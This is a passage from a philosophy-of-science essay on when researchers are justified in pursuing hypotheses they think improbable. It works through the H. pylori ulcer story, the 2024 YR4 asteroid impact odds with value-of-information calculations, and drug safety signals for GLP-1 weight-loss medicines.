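That makes coincidence unlikely, but the bacteria might still have settled in tissue that something else had damaged. Two American researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had concluded this in 1940. Marshall and Warren had some evidence against it, because the link between bacteria and gastritis also held in patients without ulcers. They conceded that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, but wrote that they believed the bacteria were a cause of gastritis and, "probably", of ulcers.

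### Why most specialists rejected the idea

Gastroenterologists already had an explanation that worked fairly well. People who produce more acid are more likely to get ulcers, and drugs that reduce acid, such as cimetidine, heal them. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting but rejected Marshall's. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases who heard him speak that year, thought "This guy is a madman". But Thagard notes that the acid theory had weak points. Nobody knew why some people produce too much acid, and ulcers often came back after treatment. Only one ulcer drug, a bismuth compound, seemed to reduce relapses, and Marshall and Warren found that it killed the bacteria.

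The bacterial theory also had a poor record. In the early twentieth century the American researcher Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,100 biopsies and found no spiral bacteria, but he had not used a silver stain. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports a computer search of the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concludes that researchers had largely abandoned the theory by then, although philosophers often say that his study ended it.

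A specialist in 1983 could therefore reasonably give the theory a low credence. Treating the question as closed would have been harder to defend, because the silver stain had revealed bacteria that most earlier studies could not have detected.

### From a swallowed culture to antibiotics

Marshall took risks before he had better evidence. In the nineteenth century Robert Koch and his colleague Friedrich Loeffler had set out three requirements for showing that a microbe causes a disease: find it consistently in the diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and use the culture to produce the disease. In mid-1984, after failing to infect pigs, Marshall swallowed a culture himself. About a week later he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed gastritis and the bacteria. The inflammation cleared up by itself and he never got an ulcer, so the experiment met the third requirement for gastritis but not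 for ulcers.

The evidence on ulcers came from treatment trials. Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to cimetidine or bismuth, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not. This comparison groups patients by whether they lost the infection, not by their assigned treatment, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Critics also suspected that bismuth itself protected the stomach. In 1993 an Austrian team used antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of the patients who stayed infected and 2% of those who did not, almost all of whom had received the antibiotics.

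In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health published *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, which uses the bacterium's present name and recommends antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry it. Most carriers never get an ulcer, and aspirin and similar drugs cause some ulcers without infection. Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

David Forman of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in Britain is a better example than Marshall of someone who worked on a hypothesis he didn't believe, because Marshall was already sure in 1983 that the bacterium was the main cause of ulcers. Forman thought Marshall's claim that bacteria cause various stomach diseases, including cancer, was a "totally crazy hypothesis", but he considered it worth demolishing. His own research later persuaded him that the infection is a major factor in stomach cancer. Other sceptics,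 including Blaser, also began studying the bacteria.

### Only credences and payoffs

On a deflationary view, there was nothing special about Forman's attitude. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a view of this kind in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), replying to Richard Rudner. Rudner had argued that scientists must make value judgements because they accept hypotheses, and how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can assign probabilities and let each decision-maker combine these with the value of each possible outcome. No single threshold for acceptance could suit every decision that depends on the same hypothesis. If he is right, "worth pursuing" describes an action, working on the hypothesis, rather than a further attitude.

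Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gastroenterologist in 1983 has a credence of 0.1 that antibiotics cure ulcers. Antibiotics would give a patient 10 units of benefit if they work, and 2 units of harm from side effects if they don't. The expected value of prescribing them is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she should not. A trial that gives antibiotics to 50 patients has an expected net harm of 40 units. But if the trial settles the matter and antibiotics work, 1,000 later patients each gain 10 units, which has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 × 10 = 1,000. She should therefore run the trial, even though her credence is too low to justify prescribing antibiotics.

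This explains Forman's conduct better than any rival view. He could think the hypothesis crazy and still want a definite answer, because so many people have stomach disease. Thagard objects that he knows of no way to find non-arbitrary probabilities for a case like this, and that people often don't reason by the rules of probability. He explains the change of opinion by how well the theory cohered with other beliefs. But the decision may not need an exact probability, since in the example above, even at a credence of 0.01, the trial is slightly better than doing nothing.

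### How much evidence lies behind a probability

A more serious difficulty is that two people can have the same credence for very different reasons. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence, roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability.

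The difference is easy to calculate with two coins. Suppose you know nothing about the first, so you treat every possible bias as equally likely, which is a Beta(1,1) distribution. You have tested the second thoroughly and are nearly sure that it is close to fair, which a Beta(500,500) distribution can represent. Under a Beta(a,b) distribution, the probability that the next toss lands heads is a/(a+b), so it is 0.5 for both coins. You then toss each coin ten times, and each lands heads eight times. To update, you add the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. The probability of heads becomes 9/12, or 0.75, for the first coin and 508/1,010, or about 0.503, for the second.

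The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that a credence reflects weight through its stability when new evidence arrives. Weight therefore affects how much an observation is worth. Suppose you watch ten tosses, then bet that the eleventh will match whichever side came up more often. With the first coin, every number of heads from zero to ten is equally likely beforehand, and your chance of winning rises from 50% to an average of 8/11, or about 73%. With the second coin, it rises to only about 50.1%.

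Ulcer research in 1983 was more like the first coin than it seemed. Palmer's 1,100 biopsies hardly counted against the bacterial theory, because his stain would probably have missed the bacteria. The success of acid-reducing drugs supported the acid theory but did not rule out a role for bacteria. A specialist might have given Rosenow's theory about teeth and tonsils the same probability as Marshall's, but researchers had already tried and failed to reproduce Rosenow's findings, so another attempt was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

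Thin evidence alone does not make a hypothesis worth studying. The answer also has to matter, and someone has to be able to get better evidence. Still, we cannot tell from a single probability which unlikely hypotheses are worth studying. A deflationist can accept this, because the Beta distributions are also made up of credences, namely credences about how the coin is biased. She needs many credences instead of one, including credences about what further evidence would show, but not another kind of attitude.

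### Commitment without belief

L. Jonathan Cohen's notion of acceptance, a policy of using a claim as a premise, is one candidate for such an attitude. It accounts better than Jeffrey's view for the fact that researchers don't recalculate every probability at each step of an experiment and have to take some things for granted, such as that a silver stain shows the bacteria reliably. But a hypothesis cannot be a premise of its own test. If Warren had read the biopsies on the assumption that the bacteria cause inflammation, he would have found what he had assumed, and the separate coding of results helped to prevent this. Cohen's acceptance therefore seems to describe a researcher's attitude to her methods better than her attitude to the hypothesis she is testing.

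In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher proposes an attitude that fits advocates better. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. On balance she agrees, but she pursues the hypothesis that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because few others are working on it. She defends this hypothesis in print and sometimes asserts it, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it.

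Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a claim in her field is ready to assert it there, thinks she is obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans research around it, and stays committed to it despite objections. She must regard it as a live option, so she must not know that it is false, and she must endorse it in order to help inquiry go well. Endorsing a claim in one field does not commit her to it in others. The sharpest contrast with belief is that it can be rational, according to Fleisher, to endorse a claim you think is more likely false than true, whereas believing it would be irrational.

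Endorsement explains why it can be good for a researcher to persist when the evidence is against her, since that evidence may turn out to be misleading. Researchers reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs in 1938, 1940 and 1975, and each time others took little notice. Perhaps they would have taken more notice if someone like Marshall had kept defending the idea. But Forman set out to refute the hypothesis. Sceptics like him pursued the theory without endorsing it, so endorsement can't be what the middle status consists of, even if it is a good attitude for some people to take. A deflationist may add that persisting is an action, and that it can have a high expected value for the field.

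Fleisher also asks which reasons can justify such a commitment. Inquisitive reasons can, like the one that the comparison with icebergs gave for working on drift. Another is that few people are working on a hypothesis. He excludes some reasons with the example of Sammy, a scientist who works better when she eats sandwiches. She is choosing between two labs that study equally viable theories, and one is closer to a sandwich shop. The sandwiches would help her research, but Fleisher thinks this reason is too weak to consider. Weighing every reason this weak would make decisions impossibly complex, and weighing only a few would distort them.

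Fischer points to an uncomfortable consequence. If such reasons fail only because they are weak, a strong enough reason of the same sort, such as whether researchers can get food on campus at all, should count. He suggests separating the merits of a theory from the merits of the setting in which people study it. The Perth group had a steady supply of biopsies and a microbiology laboratory that could grow the bacteria. These were good reasons to do the work in Perth, but not merits of the theory.

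### Keeping the question open

In a series of papers since 2013, Jane Friedman has argued that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question rather than a hypothesis, and that someone who is inquiring into a question suspends judgement about it. Lacking a belief is not enough, since a person who has never heard of the bacteria has no belief about them but has not suspended judgement.

She also argues that credences cannot define this attitude. Suppose you are agnostic about each of ten unrelated claims, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Your credence that all ten are true should be about 0.001, but it would be odd to say you have made up your mind that they are not all true when you have no idea about any of them. A very low credence can go with an open mind, which the other accounts of the middle status miss. In 1983, two specialists might both have given the bacterial theory a credence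 of 0.05, even though one had dismissed it and the other still wanted to know whether it was true.

The best objection to Friedman is that people also inquire into questions they have already answered. Arianna Falbo's *Inquiring Minds Want to Improve* (2023) argues that inquiry aims at epistemic improvement more generally, so it does not always rule out believing an answer. Marshall believed in 1983 that bacteria cause ulcers, yet he helped run the 1988 trial. Friedman could reply that Marshall was by then asking a different question, such as how to convince other doctors, but it seems more natural to say that he wanted better evidence for what he already believed. Forman's case is also a problem for her, because he seems to have disbelieved the hypothesis when he began to test it.

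A researcher who knows that a good trial will have results next year seems to have a reason to suspend judgement now. Staffel explains in *Suspension in Inquiry* that, as the philosopher Matthew McGrath has pointed out, this conflicts with the traditional view that only present evidence determines what attitude a person is justified in having. McGrath responds by distinguishing different ways of being neutral. If he is right, a researcher can be neutral because the evidence is balanced or because she is waiting for more of it. A specialist in 1983 who thought the evidence favoured acid could still have withheld a verdict until someone ran the trials.

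### Perseverance and sincerity

Kuhn thought that the first supporters of a new framework needed faith in it, and Marshall's career seems to support him. Few people would drink a bacterial culture to test a hypothesis they gave a 5% chance. But the sceptics who spent years on the same bacteria suggest that curiosity, or a wish to prove somebody wrong, can be enough. A field may need some believers without needing every researcher to be one. Fleisher argues in *Intellectual courage and inquisitive reasons* that researchers who pursue improbable theories are courageous rather than reckless if they respond to the inquisitive reasons. This standard is better than faith because critics can dispute the reasons.

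Advocacy without belief raises a worry about honesty, because when Ellie asserts in a paper that the colours are signals, she thinks the claim is probably false. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that endorsement can be fully sincere because it is not deceptive. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, he explains such assertions with a theory of conversation in which what a speaker conveys depends partly on the question under discussion. Roughly, colleagues debating a new theory take an assertion as a contribution to the debate.

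This seems right for a seminar, but it depends on everyone knowing the convention. Doctors read *The Lancet* to decide what to prescribe, and patients and journalists may hear only the flat assertion. Insiders can get confused too. In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, Cabrera argues that both critics and defenders of string theory, an untested theory of fundamental physics, have confused reasons to work on it with reasons to believe it. An advocate can avoid most of the problem by saying which kind of reason she is giving, as Warren and Marshall did in 1983 when they called the bacteria's role unproven and asked others to investigate it.

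## An asteroid with a three per cent chance of impact

Nobody in 1983 could have put an agreed probability on the bacterial theory of ulcers, but three teams used shared observations to calculate the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. They kept updating it in public, so the case shows how far credences and payoffs alone can explain an escalation. The asteroid was not an anomaly, since nothing about its orbit conflicted with accepted theory. But for about two months astronomers used some of the world's largest telescopes to investigate whether it would hit Earth, although every published estimate made an impact improbable.

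### Two months of changing odds

ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey that looks for moving objects, found the asteroid on 27 December 2024 with a 50-centimetre telescope in Chile. It had passed Earth two days earlier, at about twice the Moon's distance, and was already fading. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that three groups each initially found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032: the Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ESA's asteroid centre and the Italian service NEODyS. Within days all three had put it at level 1 of the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back to 0 soon.

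The alert came too late for some of the best measurements. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but its observers had not yet heard about the asteroid. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, thinks measurements from the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would probably have led to the asteroid's removal from the risk list early on, but Arecibo collapsed in 2020.

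The odds climbed through January as observers reported more positions. On 27 January the three teams agreed that the chance had passed 1%, which raised the asteroid to level 3. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, notified the United Nations, the first time it had sent such a notice outside an exercise. On 18 February NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, and ESA's reached 2.8%. The next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the figure. On 24 February IAWN put the chance at 0.004% and closed the alert.

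### Who moved the telescopes

The asteroid faded by about a tenth of a magnitude a day, so it soon needed larger telescopes. Telescopes with mirrors of roughly two metres, such as the Danish telescope in Chile and the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma, followed it until a bright Moon stopped observations between 9 and 15 February. The 3.6-metre Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope then took over, followed by Gemini, Keck and the Very Large Telescope, whose mirrors are eight to ten metres across. Their observations in late February showed that the asteroid was not a threat. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) record 504 observations from 63 stations.

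No single body ordered this. Webb's part began on 14 January, when Rusty Schweickart of the B612 Foundation, a private group concerned with asteroid impacts, alerted the astronomer Andy Rivkin. Rivkin asked Kelly Fast at NASA about requesting time on Webb, and she encouraged him. At a meeting on 4 February, the orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia of CNEOS reported that the probability of impact would likely drop below 0.1% (IAWN, 2025). Participants also urged observers to start requesting time on the largest telescopes "just in case", and to use it only if the odds stayed high.

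Hubble could not point at the asteroid, but Webb observed it on 8 and 26 March and again on 11 May 2025. Earth was already safe by then, but the agencies wanted to test how well Webb could measure the size of such an object. The asteroid's size came out at about 60 metres, give or take 7.

### The Torino scale

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999, mainly to help astronomers communicate with the public. The table condenses the official wording that CNEOS publishes.

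| Level | Collision and damage | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance effectively zero, or an object too small to do much harm | None |
| 1 | Extremely unlikely | No cause for public attention |
| 2 | Very unlikely; a somewhat close pass | Astronomers should pay attention; the public need not |
| 3 | Chance of 1% or more; local destruction | Astronomers should pay attention, and so should the public and officials if the date is less than ten years away |
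| 4 | Chance of 1% or more; regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Critical attention by astronomers; governments may need to plan if the date is less than ten years away |
| 6 | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | As for level 5, but within thirty years |
| 7 | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe within a century | International contingency planning |
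| 8 | Certain; local destruction | None; such impacts come once in 50 to several thousand years |
| 9 | Certain; regional devastation | None; once in 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 10 | Certain; global climatic catastrophe | None; once in 100,000 years or less often |

Levels 2 to 4 share the heading "Meriting Attention by Astronomers". An earlier version used "meriting concern", which tended to scare people, according to *Killers from Outer Space* in Science News Explores. The official text for level 3 says that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0. An astronomer who assigns level 3 is therefore telling colleagues to look at an object she expects to miss Earth. By contrast, the scales astronomers have proposed for signs of alien life grade the strength of the evidence.

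An object needs a 1% chance of impact to reach level 3, but above that the level hardly reflects how likely anyone thinks an impact is. By the official wording, an asteroid that could destroy a city stays at level 3 whether its chance of impact is 1% or 60%, and moves to level 8 only when a collision is certain. People had to look at the published estimates to find the probability itself.

### Thresholds for action

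IAWN and its partner, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan possible missions to asteroids, agreed in 2017 on when to act. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* has three rules:

- IAWN issues a warning when the chance of impact exceeds 1% and the object is larger than 10 metres.
- SMPAG starts planning possible missions when the chance exceeds 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres, and the impact would come within 50 years.
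- Preparations on the ground begin when the chance exceeds 10%, the object is larger than 20 metres, and the impact would come within 20 years.

The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. The threshold for work on the ground is higher because that work requires knowing roughly where the object would strike.

By late January, the asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared to meet the criteria for mission planning, but in early February SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend missions. It would reconsider in late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. The criteria are only guidance, and NASA reasoned that waiting would lose little time. NASA also declined to name likely impact sites, and Lindley Johnson, its former planetary defence officer, asked other organisations not to put maps of the threatened corridor online. Observers escalated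 quickly while mission planners held back. Both decisions fit the same 1 or 2% credence in an impact, because the asteroid would soon be too faint to observe, but missions could still be planned later.

### Why the odds rose before they fell

Astronomers could not say exactly where the asteroid would be in December 2032. Small errors in its measured orbit would grow over two more trips around the Sun, leaving a long, thin band of possible positions that included Earth. If every position in the band is equally likely, the chance of impact is roughly Earth's width divided by the band's length.

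Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, but its gravity pulls in some near misses, which makes the target about 17,000 kilometres wide for an asteroid at this speed. With a band 1.7 million kilometres long, the chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements halve the band and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 2%. If they halve it again and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 4%. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the chance falls to zero. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) described this pattern fifteen years earlier.

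A rise in the odds from 1% to 2% to 3% is not a reason to expect 4% and 5% next. The statistician Thomas Lumley explained why in a post from February 2025, while the odds were still changing. The estimate should be a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value (Lumley, 2025). Suppose that the chance is 1% and a night's work will shorten the band by a tenth. Earth has a 90% probability of still being inside the band, which would raise the chance to 1.11%, and a 10% probability of being outside it, which would drop the chance to zero. The average is 0.9 × 1.11%, or 1%. The chance will probably rise slightly, but the less likely fall to zero exactly balances that rise.

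The same reasoning limits how far the odds are likely to climb. If the calculations are sound, one in ten asteroids whose estimate reaches 10% will hit. An asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10%. Even at the February peak, the chance of reaching the threshold for preparations on the ground was at most 31%. In mid-January Farnocchia had put the chance that the estimate would pass 1% at 70%, which could be right only if the estimate was already at least 0.7%. About a week later the three teams' figures ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%, so his 70% was about as high as the limit, and perhaps a little higher.

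Only two asteroids in the past 25 years have reached level 3 or above, this one and Apophis, which peaked at 2.7% in 2004. Both alarms came to nothing, but that is very little evidence that the estimates were exaggerated. If both peak figures were right, there was a 94% chance that neither asteroid would hit.

### The Moon

The band still covered the Moon after it moved off Earth. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February 2025, and NASA (2025) raised it from 3.8% to 4.3% after Webb's observation in May. An impact would not have threatened people on Earth directly, but debris might have endangered satellites. Astronomers could not have seen the asteroid again from the ground until 2028.

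Webb observed the asteroid instead on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. Its figures can also be used to check the simple rule of dividing widths. Before these observations, the asteroid's predicted position along one axis had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. The range of positions that would have meant a lunar impact was 2,630 kilometres wide and lay not quite half a standard deviation from the best estimate. A normal curve then gives an impact probability of about 4.2%, close to NASA's figure.

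The new images cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. If the best estimate had then fallen in the middle of the Moon's range, the chance of impact would have jumped to about 93%. Instead, it fell about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 standard deviations, outside that range, and NASA ruled out a lunar impact in March 2026. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. de Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years, including one in 2047 that had been a remote possibility.

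IAWN's steering committee met on 25 and 26 February 2026 and concluded that possible impacts on the Moon do not require formal alerts, though a threat to people there might (IAWN, 2026).

### What a look is worth

The value of information is how much better one expects to decide after an observation than without it. Let p be the chance of impact, L the loss if the asteroid hits an unprotected Earth, and C the cost of protection, which for simplicity always works. Someone who cannot look must choose between doing nothing, at an expected cost of p × L, and protecting, at a cost of C. She picks the smaller. Someone who can first learn for certain whether the asteroid will hit pays C only if it will, so her expected cost is p × C. The difference is the value of looking:

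value of a perfect look = min(p × L, C) − p × C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 1%, the loss is 10,000 and protection costs 300. Without more information, the best choice is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 100. With perfect information the expected cost is 3, so looking is worth up to 97. The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of impact | Best choice without looking | Expected cost | Expected cost after a perfect look | Value of looking |
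|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.097 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| 3% | Either | 300 | 9 | 291 |
| 50% | Protect | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Further observation of an asteroid is worth a thousand times less at a 1 in 100,000 chance of impact than at 1%, which is why nobody requests Webb time for every asteroid on a risk list. Observation is worth most at 3%, where protecting and not protecting have the same expected loss, rather than at 50%, where one is least sure about the impact. Information is worth more the closer one is to changing a decision, and when the potential loss is large compared with the cost of protection, the decision changes at a low credence. This is a strong argument for the deflationary view, because it explains why people would work hardest on a hypothesis they think is 97% likely to be false, without having to endorse it in Fleisher's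 sense.

Real observations are imperfect, and judging them one at a time can mislead. If the chance of impact again starts at 1% and one observation halves the band, the chance becomes either 2% or zero. Doing nothing is still the best choice in both cases, so this observation alone is worth nothing. With two such observations, there is a one-in-four probability that the chance reaches 4%, where protecting costs 300 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 400. The pair is therefore worth a quarter of the 100 saved, or 25. A committee that approved telescope nights one at a time, and only if that night could change the plan, might never approve a series of nights that together could change it.

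The value of an observation also depends on what other observations will show. On 6 February ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, which is on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. The picture might have made the estimate of the asteroid's orbit ten times more precise, but telescopes on the ground could achieve the same within a month, at less risk and cost. NASA did not pursue the idea.

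### Good's theorem

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that making an observation before choosing among several acts never lowers your expected utility. The proof assumes that you lose nothing by observing, and that you then update by Bayes' rule and choose the act with the highest expected utility. Observing first raises your expected utility if some possible result would make a different act better. Frank Ramsey had written down much the same argument in the 1920s, in a note that stayed unpublished until 1990.

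The proof is short. Write e for a possible result of the observation and U(a given e) for the expected utility of act a after that result. Then

sum over e of P(e) × max U(a given e) ≥ max of the sum over e of P(e) × U(a given e),

where each maximum is over the acts. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best act available now. On the left, you may pick a different act for each result, and nothing stops you from picking the same one every time, so you cannot expect to do worse.

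The theorem holds in expectation, so a particular observation can still mislead. Every measurement that raised the estimated probability of impact towards 3.1% moved that estimate further from the truth, since the asteroid was going to miss.

Good's theorem also assumes that people will interpret the evidence correctly. The Catalina Sky Survey found four images from September 2016 that covered the place where the asteroid would have been if it were going to hit Earth. Several people inspected them and saw nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up, so not seeing it was weak evidence that it was elsewhere. The February meeting of IAWN advised using such negative observations only as a last resort and after peer review. Despite Good's theorem, ignoring free evidence can be sensible if there is a real risk that somebody will give it too much weight.

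Gathering evidence can also have side effects. The agencies published the odds as they changed, and over four weeks they handled interviews and questions for more than 75 news reports. If people panic, or a rival reacts to what you have learned, the observation has changed the stakes and Good's assumptions no longer hold. Philosophers also disagree about the rule for choosing. Lara Buchak argued in 2010 that a person may rationally give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility allows, and that such a person can have reason to refuse free evidence.

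The most practical limit is that telescope time is scarce. According to NASA's review, two new facilities, the Rubin Observatory in Chile and the NEO Surveyor space telescope, should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now. Many will be small and fade quickly. De Wit and colleagues expect the shortage to be in follow-up observations. Observers will then have to compare the value of an hour spent on one asteroid with that of the same hour spent on another, and they cannot use a theorem about free evidence to make that choice.

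## Safety signals for weight-loss drugs

Drug regulators have written something very close to the middle status into law. They call it a safety signal, which is information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, and that somebody has "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published the definition in 2010. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have adopted it, and the EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) explains it to drug companies.

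A regulator can therefore investigate a medicine without believing that it has harmed anyone. The definition sets no probability threshold like the 1% that triggers an asteroid warning. Nobody can calculate the chance that a drug causes a disease the way astronomers calculate an orbit, so experts have to judge case by case what is "sufficient".

Regulators need signals because trials run before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people took the drug in trials, the chance that at least one of them had it is about 26%.

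### From reports to a decision

Many signals start with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company tells a regulator about an event that they suspect a medicine caused. The EMA collects these in a database called EudraVigilance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own. Nobody can read every report, so software looks for disproportionate reporting, meaning an event that makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others. Suppose that a database holds 100,000 reports:

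| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by the event's share of all other reports. Here it is 20/1,000 divided by 500/99,000, or 2% divided by 0.505%, which is about 4.

A widely used rule, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, flags a drug and event for review if there are at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 40. Another approach flags the pair if there are enough reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is above 1. The interval here runs from about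 2.5 to 6.2. With only 4 reports among 200, the ratio would still be about 4, but the lower end would drop to about 1.5. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours the lower end as the threshold, without a separate minimum for the ratio.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that people who take the drug are four times as likely to have the event. The 1,000 is a number of reports, and the table does not show how many people took the drug. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million. Many events also go unreported.

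The ratio can change when the risk does not. If 1,000 more people report nausea caused by the drug, the event being studied makes up 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio falls to about 2. If a newspaper story instead prompts 20 more people to report the event, the original ratio rises to nearly 8. A review, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, warns that reading these ratios as rates or proof of causation can cause unjustified alarm. The ratios are still useful for screening because they correlate with the relative risks that epidemiologists later estimate, as the EMA's addendum notes.

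Regulators must also decide how sensitive the screening should be. A very low threshold leaves staff less time for real signals because they are investigating false ones, while a very high threshold means they may discover a harm late or never.

After the screening, people read the reports and check whether the event followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it, and whether something else could explain it. If the evidence is good enough to justify more analysis, the signal is "validated". A designated national regulator or committee member then has 30 days to decide whether it should go to the EMA's safety committee, PRAC. If PRAC wants more data, companies usually have two months to send it and the committee takes another 60 days to assess it. PRAC can then leave the matter to routine monitoring, require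 a study, change the product information, have companies write to doctors, or seek a formal review that could restrict the medicine.

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) uses "confirmed" and "refuted" in ways that are easy to misread. A "confirmed" signal is one that PRAC should discuss, and confirmation does not imply a causal relationship. A "refuted" signal is one for which assessors cannot establish causation at that point in time. A regulator can therefore confirm a signal she thinks is probably false, and a signal she refutes may later turn out to be real.

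### Suicidal thoughts

Semaglutide belongs to a class of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar after meals and reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic and Rybelsus for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. Two other weight-loss drugs, Saxenda and Zepbound, also act on the GLP-1 receptor.

In the United States, the labels of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the start. FDA (2026) explains that the warning was based on reports about older weight-loss medicines. This was a reasonable precaution, since European regulators had suspended one such drug, rimonabant, in 2008 because of its psychiatric side effects. But Ozempic, which contains the same substance as Wegovy, did not have this warning.

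In July 2023 Iceland's regulator alerted the EMA to reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and the EMA's safety committee, PRAC, began examining about 150 reports. The FDA opened an investigation the same month. Reuters counted 265 reports in the FDA's database since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The count is hard to interpret because millions of people had taken the drugs, and some would have had suicidal thoughts anyway.

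Disproportionality statistics gave some support to the worry. In 2024 Schoretsanitis and colleagues searched the WHO's database and found a reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the proportional reporting ratio, of 1.45 for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.77. That result meets a threshold that requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 1, but not one that requires a ratio of at least 2.

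Controlled comparisons did not support the suspected link to suicidal thoughts. One study of US health records compared people with overweight or obesity who started semaglutide with similar people who started other weight-loss drugs. Semaglutide users had a first record of suicidal thoughts at about a quarter of the rate of the other group (hazard ratio 0.27). Differences between the patients who get each drug probably explain part of a gap that large, but the result is hard to reconcile with a substantial harm. In April 2024 PRAC concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

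The FDA's first review of the trials also found no link, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. It therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 received a GLP-1 drug, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression or psychosis. It also used Sentinel, its network of insurance claims data, to compare 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who started an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. Intentional self-harm was no more common with GLP-1 drugs. On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the companies to remove the warning.

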